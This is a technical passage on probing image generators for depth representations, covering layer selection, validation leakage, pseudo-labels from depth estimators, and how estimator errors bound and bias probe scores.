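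Fan and colleagues tried four layers of the diffusion transformer in UniWorld-V1, a model that generates pictures and answers questions about them. They fed each layer's activations to the part that answers questions and measured its average score on spatial benchmarks. Layers 18, 28 and 53 scored 73.1, 73.2 and 73.1, while layer 17 scored 72.1. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so the gap between 17 and 18 may be mostly variation between training runs. More seriously, replacing the activations with random numbers still gave a score of 72.8 in the final setup, compared with 73.7 for the real activations and 71.9 for a model without the pathway that feeds them in. These results give little evidence about where the transformer represents depth.

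In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that the size of FLUX.1's activations changes considerably across layers and timesteps, and that a few dozen directions contain most of the variation. Probes trained with the same learning rate on every layer may therefore do badly on some layers just because the activations there are large or small. Rescaling the activations before training makes the comparison between layers fairer.

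Researchers also can't copy the best layer from another model. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) reports that how representations change from layer to layer depends on how the transformer was trained. It studies smaller models and notes a gap between them and systems such as FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 double-stream blocks and no single-stream blocks, so the preference for single-stream blocks in FLUX.1 doesn't help in choosing a layer for that model.

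### Selecting on validation data

The best setting is hard to predict, so researchers have to search for it, and the search can produce a good score by luck. Suppose a generator doesn't represent depth at all. Researchers test a probe at each of 240 combinations of layer and step, the number Chen and colleagues used, on the same 100 yes-no questions about depth. Each probe performs at chance, with an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, or about 64%. A researcher who reported only that probe would seem to have found a representation of depth.

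In practice the scores are not independent, because neighbouring layers and steps have similar activations. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ and each score has a standard deviation of σ, the expected inflation is

2.8 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the best probe in the example would score about 54%. More test questions also help, because they reduce σ. But thousands of questions about a few hundred photographs reduce it less than the same number of independent questions would, because questions about the same room tend to be easy or hard together.

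Researchers therefore divide the images into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, choose the layer and timestep on the validation set, and score only the chosen combination on the test set. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* uses 400 training, 100 validation and 654 test photographs for its depth question. It also takes the training and validation photographs from different scenes. Otherwise a probe could do well on validation by using features of a particular room, and the search would favour layers that make rooms easy to recognize.

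Their search seems to have inflated the scores very little. The selected settings had an average AUC over the seven properties of 91.2% on the validation set and 91.1% on the test set. The comparison is approximate because the two sets may differ in difficulty, but a large effect of luck would probably have produced a bigger gap.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, compared settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main result. The average spatial score was 73.0, 73.7, 73.1 and 73.5 at timesteps 50, 100, 200 and 300, and they adopted 100. The mean of the four scores is 73.3, so choosing the best timestep added almost 0.4 points to the reported gain of 1.8. Part of that may be a real advantage of timestep 100, but checking this would require new test questions.

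A subtler form of selection can occur during training. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) trained a separate depth probe for each of 36 layers in a model that interprets images, and reported each probe's "best held-out" score. If that means the best score from the 20 training rounds, every reported score is somewhat too high. The comparison between layers is less affected, because each layer's score was picked from the same number of rounds.

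The number of settings tried also matters when researchers compare generators with other networks. Researchers can take activations from a diffusion model at many noise levels, while DINOv2 gives one set per layer. If they picked the best setting on the test set, the diffusion model could score higher just because it had more settings to try. Publishing the whole grid of scores, as in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, lets readers judge how much the choice of setting matters. In one layer of that grid, accuracy at six timesteps from 1 to 100 varied between 88.3% and 89.6% with no clear trend, so the highest value is weak evidence for a best timestep.

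## Using pretrained depth estimators to supply the labels

Generated pictures have no measured depth, so researchers run a pretrained depth estimator on the finished picture and use its output, called a pseudo-label, as the correct answer. They then train the probe to match these pseudo-labels. The meaning of the probe's score depends on what the estimator outputs and whether the estimator is related to the generator.

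### How MiDaS learned from incompatible data

Ranftl and colleagues wanted MiDaS to work on any photograph, but no single dataset was varied enough, so they combined five for the 2019 version. These were 3,600 curated stereo pictures, 130,000 photographs with depth reconstructed from many views, 220,000 indoor pictures from a depth camera, 1.5 million frames of stereo video from the web, and 75,000 frames from 3D films such as *Hugo*.

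These sources measure depth differently. The depth camera gives depth in metres, while reconstruction from many photographs gives depth up to an unknown scale. For 3D films, software measures how far each point shifts sideways between the left-eye and right-eye frames. This displacement is proportional to inverse depth, but the factor depends on the camera spacing, which the researchers didn't know. Post-production may also slide the frames sideways, which adds the same unknown constant to the displacement at every pixel.

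Ranftl and colleagues therefore had the network predict inverse depth and used a loss that ignores both unknowns. For a map d, they compute a typical value t and a typical spread s, then normalize every pixel:

t = median of d

s = average of |d_i − t|

d̂_i = (d_i − t) / s

They normalize the reference map d* in the same way. With M valid pixels, the loss is

L = (1 / 2M) · Σ |d̂_i − d̂*_i|

where the sum covers only the 80% of pixels with the smallest differences. Dropping the rest keeps gross errors in the reference maps from influencing training. A second term, with half the weight, compares how the two maps change from pixel to pixel, which makes depth edges sharper.

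For example, the relative values for the room in the first section, 13, 8 and 5.5, have a median of 8 and an average distance from the median of 2.5, so they become 2, 0 and −1. The true inverse depths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have a median of 0.5 and an average distance of 0.25, so they also become 2, 0 and −1. The loss is zero, although the original numbers differ.

Combining datasets helped more than using a larger one. Ranftl and colleagues started with a model trained on the 3,600 curated pictures. Further training on any one of the larger datasets made its average result on six unfamiliar test sets 10% to 21% worse, but training on all five together made it 22% better.

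Since the loss doesn't penalize a wrong scale or shift, both can vary from picture to picture. Chen and colleagues describe MiDaS's output as proportional to inverse distance, which overlooks the shift. The omission doesn't affect their RMSE, because they compared the probe's output directly with the MiDaS map, but it would matter to anyone converting a probe's output into distances.

### Fitting a scale and shift

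When researchers align a relative map with a reference by least squares, they can calculate the scale a and the shift b directly. If p is the prediction, r the reference, and p̄ and r̄ their averages, then

a = Σ (p_i − p̄)(r_i − r̄) / Σ (p_i − p̄)²

b = r̄ − a · p̄

Suppose the predictions at four pixels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reference values are 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 7.9. The averages are 2.5 and 5. The numerator of the fraction is 9.8 and the denominator is 5, so a = 1.96 and b = 5 − 1.96 × 2.5 = 0.1.

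| Prediction | Reference | Aligned prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.06 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.98 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.94 | 0.04 |

The alignment reduces the RMSE from 2.72 to 0.09.

The formula also allows a negative scale, so a probe that exactly reversed near and far would still get an excellent score. If the prediction were 4, 3, 2 and 1, for example, the fit would give a = −1.96 and b = 9.9, and the remaining error would be just as small. Researchers should therefore require a positive scale, as *MoGe-3* (2026) does when training the current estimator of the same name.

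Unknown scales and shifts also make the probe harder to train. If two pictures had identical activations but one had the labels 13, 8 and 5.5 and the other 1, 0.5 and 0.25, no set of weights could fit both. Normalizing each label map first removes the conflict, for example by subtracting the map's median and dividing by the average distance from it, as MiDaS does.

### What an unknown shift does to distances

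An unknown scale leaves a scene's proportions intact, but a shift in inverse depth distorts them. The table shows what happens to the same room when the inverse depths are too high by 0.1:

| | Lamp | Chair | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True depth, in metres | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| True inverse depth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Inverse depth plus 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Depth calculated from the shifted value | 0.91 | 1.67 | 2.86 |

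The order is still correct, but the wall is only 3.1 times as far away as the lamp instead of four times. The error grows with distance. A mountain one kilometre away would come out at 9.9 metres, and nothing could come out at more than 10 metres. Flat surfaces stay flat under this shift, but the angles between them change, so a rectangular room becomes skewed. A probe trained on MiDaS labels can therefore show that the activations contain the order of surfaces, but it can't show whether they contain the room's true proportions.

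### Estimators since MiDaS

*Iris-Z* (Cañada and Garabito, 2026) describes how later estimators gained accuracy from more training data. The developers of Depth Anything trained a teacher network on pictures with known depth, then used it to label about 62 million more pictures for training the final model. For version 2, they trained the teacher only on rendered scenes. A probe trained on Depth Anything's output therefore learns from a model that was trained largely on another model's depth estimates.

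MoGe-3 learns from 17 datasets of rendered scenes and eight of real ones. Its component for correcting fine detail, such as fence railings, learns only from rendered scenes because sensor data are not precise enough.

Other developers worked on predicting depth in metres. This requires information about the camera, because a zoom lens can make a distant car look as large as a near one. Metric3D converts each picture to the view of a standard camera, while UniDepth predicts the camera's properties along with the depth. MoGe-3 predicts the scene's shape and its scale in metres separately. The scale is harder to get right. MoGe-3's average error for depth in metres is about 15%, compared with 5.5% after its predictions are aligned with the true depths, although the two averages cover slightly different benchmarks.

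Multi-view models compare several pictures of the same scene, so they can use how points move between views as well as cues such as typical object sizes. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* takes its labels from one such model, VGGT. The paper gives its probe the features for only four frames of each video and weights the training loss at each pixel by VGGT's confidence, so uncertain labels have less influence. Depth Anything 3 also accepts several views, and VGGT-Ω, a successor to VGGT, appeared in 2026.

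A single generated picture offers only one view, so these models lose their main advantage. They are more useful for generated video, but only if the frames show a consistent scene. If a building changes shape as the camera moves, no single reconstruction can match every frame.

### What each kind of label can support

Papers use "relative depth" for several kinds of output. The unknown scale and shift apply to inverse depth in MiDaS, to depth itself in MoGe-3 (before it applies its metric scale), and to the logarithm of distance in Iris-Z. Adding a constant to the logarithms multiplies every distance by the same factor, but rescaling them raises the distances to a power. For example, halving the logarithms turns distances of 1, 2 and 4 into 1, about 1.4 and 2.

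The table gives possible labels for the lamp, chair and wall, together with the strongest claim that each kind of label allows:

| Kind of label | Possible values | What a successful probe can show |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | First, second, third | The chair is nearer than the wall |
| Inverse depth, unknown scale and shift | 13, 8, 5.5 | Inverse depth falls twice as much from lamp to chair as from chair to wall |
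| Depth, unknown scale and shift | 5, 7, 11 | The gap between chair and wall is twice the gap between lamp and chair |
| Log depth, unknown scale and shift | 0, 1, 2 | The wall is as many times farther than the chair as the chair is than the lamp |
| Depth, unknown scale | 5, 10, 20 | The wall is four times as far away as the lamp |
| Metric depth | 1, 2, 4 | The wall is four metres away |

Even with metric labels, a score computed after fitting a scale and shift for each picture cannot support a claim about metres.

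Metric labels for generated pictures need particular caution because an invented room has no true size. If an estimator puts its wall four metres away, the label means that a real room that looked the same would probably have a wall about that far away. A probe can show that the generator's activations agree with this guess. To claim that a probe recovers measured distances, researchers have to test it on photographs with sensor data or on rendered scenes.

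### When the estimator is related to the generator

Some of the most accurate estimators are modified image generators. Marigold is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to output depth maps, and Marigold V2 (2026) applies the same approach to newer diffusion transformers. Both Iris-Z and the estimator in *EagleDepth* started from versions of FLUX.2.

Testing an image generator with labels from a depth estimator built from that same generator is partly circular. The two networks share much of what they learned, so they may make the same mistakes. A probe can then predict some of the estimator's errors from the generator's activations, and these predictions are scored as correct.

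A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true inverse depths have a variance of 1 and the estimator adds unrelated errors with a variance of 0.2, so that the labels have a variance of 1.2. A probe that recovers the true values perfectly would score

R² = 1 − 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.83

If the probe could predict both the true depth and the estimator's errors from the activations, it could score 1.0. The generator would then seem to represent depth better than an unrelated network, even if both represented it equally well.

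The same problem arises when the estimator shares a backbone, the pretrained network that extracts its features, with one of the models being compared. VGGT builds on DINO features. The video study took its labels from VGGT, used a smaller version of VGGT's design for its probe, and included DINOv2 among the models it compared. This may have favoured DINOv2, but the best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, still had a much lower error in locating points on the CO3Dv2 videos (0.284, compared with 0.559 for DINOv2). The main finding therefore probably holds, but a bias in the labels or probe could account for smaller differences, such as the one between DINOv2's depth error of 0.209 and the 0.214 of V-JEPA, a video model trained without labels.

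The name of an estimator often doesn't reveal what it was built on:

| Estimator | Built on | Avoid when testing |
|---|---|---|
| MiDaS (2019 version) | ResNeXt-101, an image classifier | That classifier |
| MoGe-3 | DINOv2 | DINOv2 |
| VGGT | DINO features | DINO models |
| Marigold | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion |
| Iris-Z, EagleDepth | FLUX.2 | FLUX models |

Two estimators can also be related. Pixel-Perfect Depth, for instance, uses the image encoder from Depth Anything V2, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

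Overlap between the photographs used to train the generator and the estimator is a lesser concern, because the generator was not necessarily trained on the matching depth maps. But both may have learned the same habits of photographers, such as focusing on a nearby subject and blurring the background. Iris-Z's training data also include generated pictures, which could have come from the generator under test.

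Complete independence is probably impossible, since estimators and generators both learn from large collections of ordinary pictures. Researchers can still avoid estimators that started from an image generator or that share a backbone with any model in the comparison. They can also repeat the scoring with a second, unrelated estimator and check whether the models keep the same ranking. Or they can ask people which of two marked points is nearer. Depth in the Wild, one of the test sets that Ranftl and colleagues used, contains such judgements for about half a million photographs. Human judgements of this kind support claims only about depth order, but they don't depend on any estimator.

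### Choosing an estimator and preparing the pictures

MoGe-3 is a sensible first choice for a study of FLUX.2 that doesn't include DINOv2. Avoiding the FLUX-based estimators reduces accuracy only slightly. In Cañada and Garabito's own tests, the larger Iris-Z model had an average error of 3.56%, compared with 3.70% for MoGe-3. Iris-Z starts from random noise, so its developers combine ten runs for each picture. This takes about 15 seconds, while MoGe-3 takes 0.4 seconds. Labelling 1,000 pictures would take about four hours with Iris-Z and seven minutes with MoGe-3.

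Choosing an estimator is harder if the comparison includes DINOv2. The 2019 version of MiDaS is unrelated to both DINOv2 and the diffusion models, but it is much less accurate than current estimators. It is probably most useful for producing a second set of labels to check whether the ranking of the models holds.

Researchers should run the estimator at a resolution similar to the one it was trained on, because a larger input can make the labels worse. In *EagleDepth*'s comparison, the estimator InfiniDepth had an error of 31.3% on one set of rendered 4K pictures at full size, but 11.6% when the input was 504 by 896 pixels. For MiDaS, Ranftl and colleagues usually resized the longer side of test pictures to 384 pixels. A probe loses little from this reduction because its grid is usually much coarser.

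Estimators may also define distance differently. Iris-Z measures the straight-line distance from the camera to each point, while MoGe-3 measures how far away each point is along the direction the camera faces. For a flat wall facing a camera with a 90-degree field of view, the first measure is 41% greater at the left and right edges than at the centre, but the second is the same everywhere. Researchers have to convert the maps to one definition before comparing them.

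Sky has no surface to measure, so every estimator needs a convention for labelling it. When Ranftl and colleagues prepared the film frames for training MiDaS, they gave sky the lowest inverse depth elsewhere in the frame. If the farthest visible object was a wall five metres away, the sky got the same label as the wall. Iris-Z reserves a separate value for sky, and MoGe-3 outputs a mask of valid pixels. The safest approach is to mask out the sky before normalizing the labels and leave it out of the depth score. Otherwise, a probe can score well just by recognizing sky. If sky with an inverse depth of zero fills half the picture, and the inverse depths of the rest are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, a probe that predicts only the average of each half gets an R² of 0.86.

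The correct depth for flat artwork is ambiguous, because a drawing of a street has both a flat surface and a depicted scene. Ranftl and colleagues report that MiDaS often estimates the depicted depth when a photograph contains a painting. A researcher may want the depicted depth for a generated drawing, but estimators learn mainly from photographs and realistic renderings, so their labels for drawings are less reliable. When an estimator treats a picture as flat, normalization turns small errors into large differences in the labels, because it stretches a map that varies only between 0.50 and 0.52 to the same range as a map of a long street.

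Researchers can therefore reasonably exclude flat artwork from the main test, along with pictures too garbled to have a clear layout. They should set the exclusion rules before seeing any probe scores and report how many pictures they removed. Removing every picture on which two estimators disagree would be less subjective than sorting by hand, but it would also remove scenes that are merely difficult. Scoring the excluded pictures separately would show how much the result depends on leaving them out.

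## How accurate depth estimators are, and what their errors do to a probe result

Choosing an estimator unrelated to the generator prevents one kind of misleading agreement, but every estimator makes mistakes, and a probe trained on its output is trained on those mistakes too. Mistakes that the probe cannot predict from the generator's activations lower its score, while predictable ones may raise it, even though they make the probe's depth maps less accurate.

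### Benchmark scores

Researchers compare depth estimators mainly on five image datasets with measured depth. NYUv2 and ScanNet show rooms recorded with depth cameras, and KITTI shows streets recorded from a car with a laser scanner. ETH3D and DIODE contain indoor and outdoor scenes measured with laser scanners. Researchers call a score zero-shot if the estimator's developers did not train it on that dataset.

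Cañada and Garabito ran several current estimators on all five sets, using the evaluation method from *Marigold V2* (Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues, 2026). This method aligns each prediction with the measured depth by RANSAC, which fits a scale and shift to a few random pixels, repeats this many times and keeps the fit that agrees with the most pixels. A badly wrong region therefore barely affects the alignment of the rest. The fit uses the logarithm of depth.

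In each cell of the table, the first number is the absolute relative error in percent and the second is the percentage of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth:

| Pictures | Iris-Z, larger model (2026) | MoGe-3 (2026) | Marigold V2 (2026) | DPT (2021) | MiDaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 1.90 / 99.3 | 2.65 / 98.5 | 3.58 / 98.0 | 9.8 / 90.3 | 11.1 / 88.5 |
| KITTI | 4.16 / 98.6 | 3.98 / 98.3 | 5.41 / 97.4 | 10.0 / 90.1 | 23.6 / 63.0 |
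| ETH3D | 1.76 / 99.6 | 2.06 / 99.6 | 2.78 / 99.2 | 7.8 / 94.6 | 18.4 / 75.2 |
| ScanNet | 2.25 / 98.9 | 2.86 / 98.3 | 3.65 / 97.9 | 8.2 / 93.4 | 12.1 / 84.6 |
| DIODE | 4.50 / 97.7 | 4.03 / 97.6 | 5.07 / 97.1 | – | – |

The last two columns come from Pavlovic and colleagues, who took them from an earlier paper. *EagleDepth* lists exactly the same MiDaS scores, although its developers tested at a different resolution, so they probably copied the scores too. It is therefore unclear which alignment was used for the MiDaS scores. But alignment alone is unlikely to explain the gap between MiDaS and MoGe-3, since MiDaS's errors are four to nine times as large.

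The group that developed MiDaS later developed DPT, and newer releases of the MiDaS software use it. In a probe study, "MiDaS" alone could therefore refer to either network, and their errors on KITTI differ by more than a factor of two.

Current estimators all place at least 97% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so this score hardly distinguishes them. Relative error still does, but it depends heavily on the evaluation method. Three 2026 papers report relative errors of 9.6%, 4.7% and 3.1% for MoGe-2 on DIODE. Marigold V2's error on ETH3D is 2.78% with its own evaluation method and 4.83% with MoGe-3's. Cañada and Garabito attribute such differences to how each method prepares the data. One uses the original pictures with fixed depth ranges, while the other re-renders each picture as an undistorted, centred view. The two methods also align predictions differently. A difference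 of one percentage point between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one estimator is better.

Errors are much larger without alignment. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators that give depth in metres. MoGe-2 was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for only 63% of KITTI pixels. *MoGe-3* reports 98% for the same estimator after alignment. Vision Banana, the system introduced in Gabeur and colleagues' paper, had an average error of 11.6% over six datasets. It was within that factor for 92% of pixels on KITTI but only 64% on nuScenes, another set of street scenes. Labels in metres for generated pictures are probably off by at least 10% on average, and there is the further problem that an invented room has no true size.

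### Errors in the measured depth

The measurements used as the correct answer also contain errors. NYUv2's depth camera projects a pattern of dots and measures how far each dot appears shifted sideways. If f is the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between projector and camera, and s the shift, the distance is

Z = f · b / s

A small error Δs in the shift therefore causes a distance error of about

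ΔZ = Z² · Δs / (f · b)

For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a spacing of 7.5 centimetres and a typical shift error of a tenth of a pixel, the distance error is 0.2 centimetres at one metre, 3.6 centimetres at four metres and 22 centimetres at ten metres. The error therefore rises from 0.2% to 2.2% of the distance. The best estimators now average about 2% error on NYUv2, so sensor noise may account for a noticeable part of that error, especially in the far half of a room.

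Depth sensors also fail to measure some pixels. A depth camera often gets no usable reading from a window, a mirror or a very dark surface, and nothing beyond its range. Laser scanners on cars measure only a sparse set of points. Benchmarks score only the pixels that have a measurement, so they leave out many of the places where estimation is hardest. An average error of 2% on NYUv2 is therefore weak evidence of how well an estimator handles a glass door. When researchers use an estimator to label generated pictures, however, they usually get a value for every pixel, including any that show glass doors.

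Rendered scenes have no holes of this kind, but their depth can still be noisy along edges. Pavlovic and colleagues show this for HyperSim, a widely used set of rendered interiors. The renderer samples points within each pixel, so where a thin or transparent object covers only part of a pixel, the recorded depth is that of the object or the background more or less at random. An estimator would have to reproduce that noise to get a perfect score.

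### Thin structures and object edges

*EagleDepth* reports errors separately for regions with fine detail in Synth4K, a benchmark of rendered 4K pictures. Averaged over its five subsets, the absolute relative errors are:

| Estimator | Whole picture | Fine detail only |
|---|---|---|
| EagleDepth | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Pixel-Perfect Depth | 12.3% | 24.7% |
| MoGe-2 | 16.4% | 24.2% |

Pixel-Perfect Depth looks clearly better than MoGe-2 on whole pictures, but the two are about equally inaccurate in detailed regions. MoGe-2 was also at a disadvantage in this test because most estimators do worse on inputs much larger than their training pictures.

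*MoGe-3* uses a stricter test. It selects small regions with thin or complex shapes, shifts the prediction in each region to fit the true depth, and counts the pixels that are then within 1% of it. The larger version of the model had the best result, 54%. The paper also tests whether predicted depth edges are within one pixel of the real ones. The score combines the share of predicted edges that are real with the share of real edges that the estimator found, and no estimator scored above 20%.

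One cause is averaging. Suppose an edge pixel is equally likely to belong to a lamp one metre away or a wall four metres away. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 2.5 metres, where there is no surface. If the depth map is turned into a three-dimensional scene, such pixels float between the lamp and the wall, so researchers call them flying pixels. In estimators built on latent diffusion, the VAE also blurs depth edges, even when it only compresses and restores a correct depth map.

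Pavlovic and colleagues' edge measurements suggest that wrong depth values are a bigger problem than misplaced edges. For each pixel on an object boundary, they took the smallest difference between the predicted inverse depth and any true value in a surrounding square. Enlarging the square from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels should remove the error caused by edges that are two or three pixels out of place, but it reduced Marigold V2's error only from 0.352 to 0.320.

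These problems barely affect the usual scores. When Pavlovic and colleagues added a training step to sharpen edges, the edge error fell from 0.449 to 0.352, while the average relative error stayed almost the same (4.10% and 4.12%).

Slightly misplaced edges matter little for a probe with a coarse grid. If each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, moving a vertical edge by two pixels changes the average label in that block by a sixteenth of the depth difference across the edge. Missing a fence or railings altogether is more serious, because the average label for the whole block is wrong. Scoring at full resolution also gives edge pixels more influence.

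### Surfaces with two plausible depths

As with flat artwork, the correct depth label for glass, mirrors and pictures within pictures depends on whether the label should describe the physical surface or the scene visible in or through it. If a mirror three metres away shows a chair that appears to be five metres away, an estimator that follows the visible scene will label that part of the mirror as five metres away. The same applies to a television screen or a hole painted on a pavement as an illusion. Pavlovic and colleagues treat estimating the depth of what is visible through glass as a separate task from ordinary depth estimation.

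Pavlovic and colleagues point out that sensors measure transparent and reflective surfaces poorly and that estimators trained on those measurements inherit this weakness. An estimator may therefore give the depth of a reflective surface in one picture and the depth of the reflected scene in the next. Better sensors would not fully solve this, because a generator might represent either depth, or both.

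Small regions of this kind can have a large effect on R². Suppose a mirror covers 5% of a picture and its label is wrong by two standard deviations of the picture's depth. This adds 0.05 × 2² = 0.2 to the average squared error, measured as a fraction of the variance in depth. The same error would lower the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 by at most five percentage points.

### Distance, camera angle and style

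Depth is hard to label precisely in distant regions because a small change in the picture can correspond to a large change in distance. Some training methods also remove some of the depth information. For Marigold V2, Pavlovic and colleagues clip the farthest 2% of pixels in each training picture to a single depth value. If those pixels show a row of houses with hills behind it, the training target puts both at the same distance.

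Depth errors for distant objects hardly affect R² when the labels are in inverse depth. Overestimating depth by 10% changes the inverse depth by 0.09 for an object at one metre, but by only 0.002 for one at 50 metres.

An unusual camera angle can mislead an estimator that relies on where things appear in the picture. On flat ground, a point y pixel rows below the horizon is at a distance of

Z = f · h / y

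where h is the height of the camera. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.65 metres above the road, a point 100 rows below the horizon is 11.6 metres away. If the camera tilts down by two degrees, the horizon moves up by about 24 rows. An estimator that still assumed the usual horizon would count only 76 rows and give 15.2 metres, which is about 30% too far. Real estimators use other cues as well, so their errors are probably smaller. But most benchmark pictures come from cameras held or mounted roughly level, and good scores on them don't show how an estimator would handle a view from a ceiling or straight down a staircase.

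Recognizing objects is another important cue. The MoGe-3 paper tests its detail refiner with and without features from DINOv2, a network that captures what a picture shows. With these features, the refiner raised the share of pixels accurate to within 1% in detailed regions from 47.1% to 51.4%, but with pixel colours instead, it reached only 48.1%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on information about what the picture shows, even though the task was to correct local shape. An estimator that relies on such information may do worse on objects of unfamiliar shape or size, which image generators can easily produce.

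The closest standard tests for non-photographic styles are Sintel and Spring, which consist of frames from computer-animated films. After alignment, the larger version of MoGe-3 has an average error of 10.9% on Sintel and 12.1% on Spring, compared with 2.6% on the indoor photographs in NYUv2. Style is probably not the only reason for this gap, because the films also differ from indoor photographs in lighting, motion blur and range of distances. Both films have realistic perspective and shading, so errors on watercolours or line drawings could be larger, but drawings have no measured depth to check against.

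### Testing estimators on generated pictures

The same difficulty applies to all generated pictures. One way around it is to start with a depth map and generate a picture to match it. Tosi, Zama Ramirez and Poggi (2024), in *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation*, did this to turn easy pictures into difficult ones with the same layout. They then trained estimators to give each difficult picture the depth estimated for its easy version. *BRIDGE* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, with 20 million pictures generated from seven sets of rendered scenes.

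Both projects made these pictures to train estimators, but researchers could also use them to test one, by running it on each generated picture and comparing the result with the original depth map. Any difference would combine the estimator's error with the generator's failure to follow the map. If the two were independent, the measured error would on average be larger than the estimator's own, so the test would understate the estimator's accuracy. In Tosi and colleagues' method, however, the depth for the easy pictures comes from an estimator, so that estimator's mistakes would count as correct. Depth maps from rendered scenes avoid this problem.

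*BRIDGE* also makes the reverse comparison, from depth map to picture. It fed depth maps from different estimators to ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a depth map, and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. Pictures generated from its own estimator's maps looked closer to the originals than those generated from Depth Anything V2's. This is a useful visual check, but the result also depends on how ControlNet responds to each style of depth map.

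### Random label error limits the score

The limit of 0.83 in the earlier example of unrelated label errors is one case of a general formula. If each label is the true depth d plus an error e that is unrelated to the generator's activations, a probe's score cannot exceed

highest R² = 1 − var(e) / (var(d) + var(e)) = var(d) / (var(d) + var(e))

If the error variance is a tenth of the variance of true depth, the limit is 1 / 1.1, or 0.91.

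Benchmark scores allow a rough estimate of this limit. For small errors, as Pavlovic and colleagues note, the difference between the logarithms of predicted and true depth is about equal to the relative error. For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is 1.25 times the average absolute error. Suppose that the log depths in a picture have a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of the pixels are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical distance. The limits for labels in log depth are then:

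| Labels | Average relative error | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| MoGe-3 on NYUv2 | 2.65% | 0.996 |
| MoGe-3 on Sintel | 10.9% | 0.93 |
| MiDaS on NYUv2 | 11.1% | 0.93 |
| MiDaS on KITTI | 23.6% | 0.74 |

One of the best current estimators is about as inaccurate on animated films as MiDaS is on ordinary rooms. The KITTI value is especially rough because the approximation holds only for small errors.

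The real limits are probably lower, because errors are concentrated in a few places. If the 2.65% average error came entirely from 5% of the pixels, those pixels would be off by 53% on average, and the limit would fall from 0.996 to about 0.95.

If the depth estimator's errors are random, researchers can correct a probe's score for them. The probe's expected R² is the share of the variation in true depth that it captures, multiplied by the limit, so dividing the observed R² by the limit estimates that share. Chen and colleagues' probe had an R² of about 0.78. If the limit were 0.91, the probe would capture about 86% of the variation in true depth.

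Random errors in the training labels also do little harm. They make the fitted weights less precise, but they average out with enough pictures, so a probe's predictions can be closer to the true depth than the labels it learned from.

### Label errors that the probe can learn

If an estimator's errors follow from something in the picture, the activations may contain that information too. Suppose the estimator labels blurred regions as too far away, so that

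label = d + 0.5 · blur

Let true depth and blur each have a variance of 1 and be unrelated to each other. The labels then have a variance of 1.25. Suppose the generator's activations contain half of the variation in true depth. The result depends on whether the activations also contain the blur:

| | Blur not readable | Blur readable |
|---|---|---|
| R² against the labels | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| R² against true depth | 0.50 | 0.25 |

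In the first case, the probe predicts only the readable half of the depth, and scoring it against the labels understates its accuracy. In the second, the probe also learns to add 0.5 times the blur, which brings its predictions closer to the labels but farther from the true depth. A researcher who had only the labels would conclude that the second generator represents depth better, although both contain the same information about depth.

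The correction for random error would make this worse. Dividing 0.60 by the limit of 0.80 for these labels would give 0.75, three times the true score.

Estimators' errors are probably closer to the second case. Most estimators give the same output every time for the same picture, so their errors depend only on what the picture contains. Iris-Z is a partial exception, because it starts from random noise. When Cañada and Garabito ran the smaller model with ten random starts of four denoising steps each, instead of five starts of two steps each, the average error fell only from 3.27% to 3.11%. If differences between random starts caused most of the error, doubling the number of starts should have reduced it much more.

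Comparisons with people also suggest that the errors are systematic. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared estimators with human judgements of distance at 16 points in each picture, using photographs from KITTI and NYU. People and estimators both tend to be right, so an ordinary correlation between them would be high even if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the part that true depth explains:

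r(m, h | d) = (r_mh − r_md · r_hd) / √((1 − r_md²)(1 − r_hd²))

Suppose an estimator's output has a correlation of 0.95 with true depth, the average human judgement has a correlation of 0.90 with true depth, and the two have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between the estimator's output and the human judgement, controlling for true depth, is then 0.33. This means that the estimator and people tend to be wrong in the same direction.

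In the study, the estimators selected for closer inspection partly reproduced some of the human biases, even after the researchers removed differences in scale and shift. Estimates in absolute units also compressed distant depth. Results for single pictures are imprecise, because with 16 points a partial correlation varies by about 0.29 through chance. But any mistakes that people and estimators share probably come from cues in the pictures, and an image generator trained on similar pictures could easily pick up the same cues.

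### Checking the labels

The most direct check is to score the probe on pictures with measured or rendered depth. Researchers can train the probe on an estimator's labels for some photographs, then score it on new photographs against both the estimator's labels and the measured depth. In the blur example, this check would reveal the drop from 0.60 to 0.25. It would not show whether the same drop occurs on generated pictures, but a large gap between the two scores would be a reason to distrust the labels there too.

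Researchers can also test whether the probe has learned the estimator's mistakes. They subtract the true depth from both the probe's output and the estimator's, then correlate the two sets of errors. In the example, the correlation is zero when blur is not readable and 0.58 when it is. This test needs very accurate reference depth, because sensor noise enters both subtractions and makes the errors look related even when they aren't. Rendered scenes work better, if the researchers leave out thin structures and edges.

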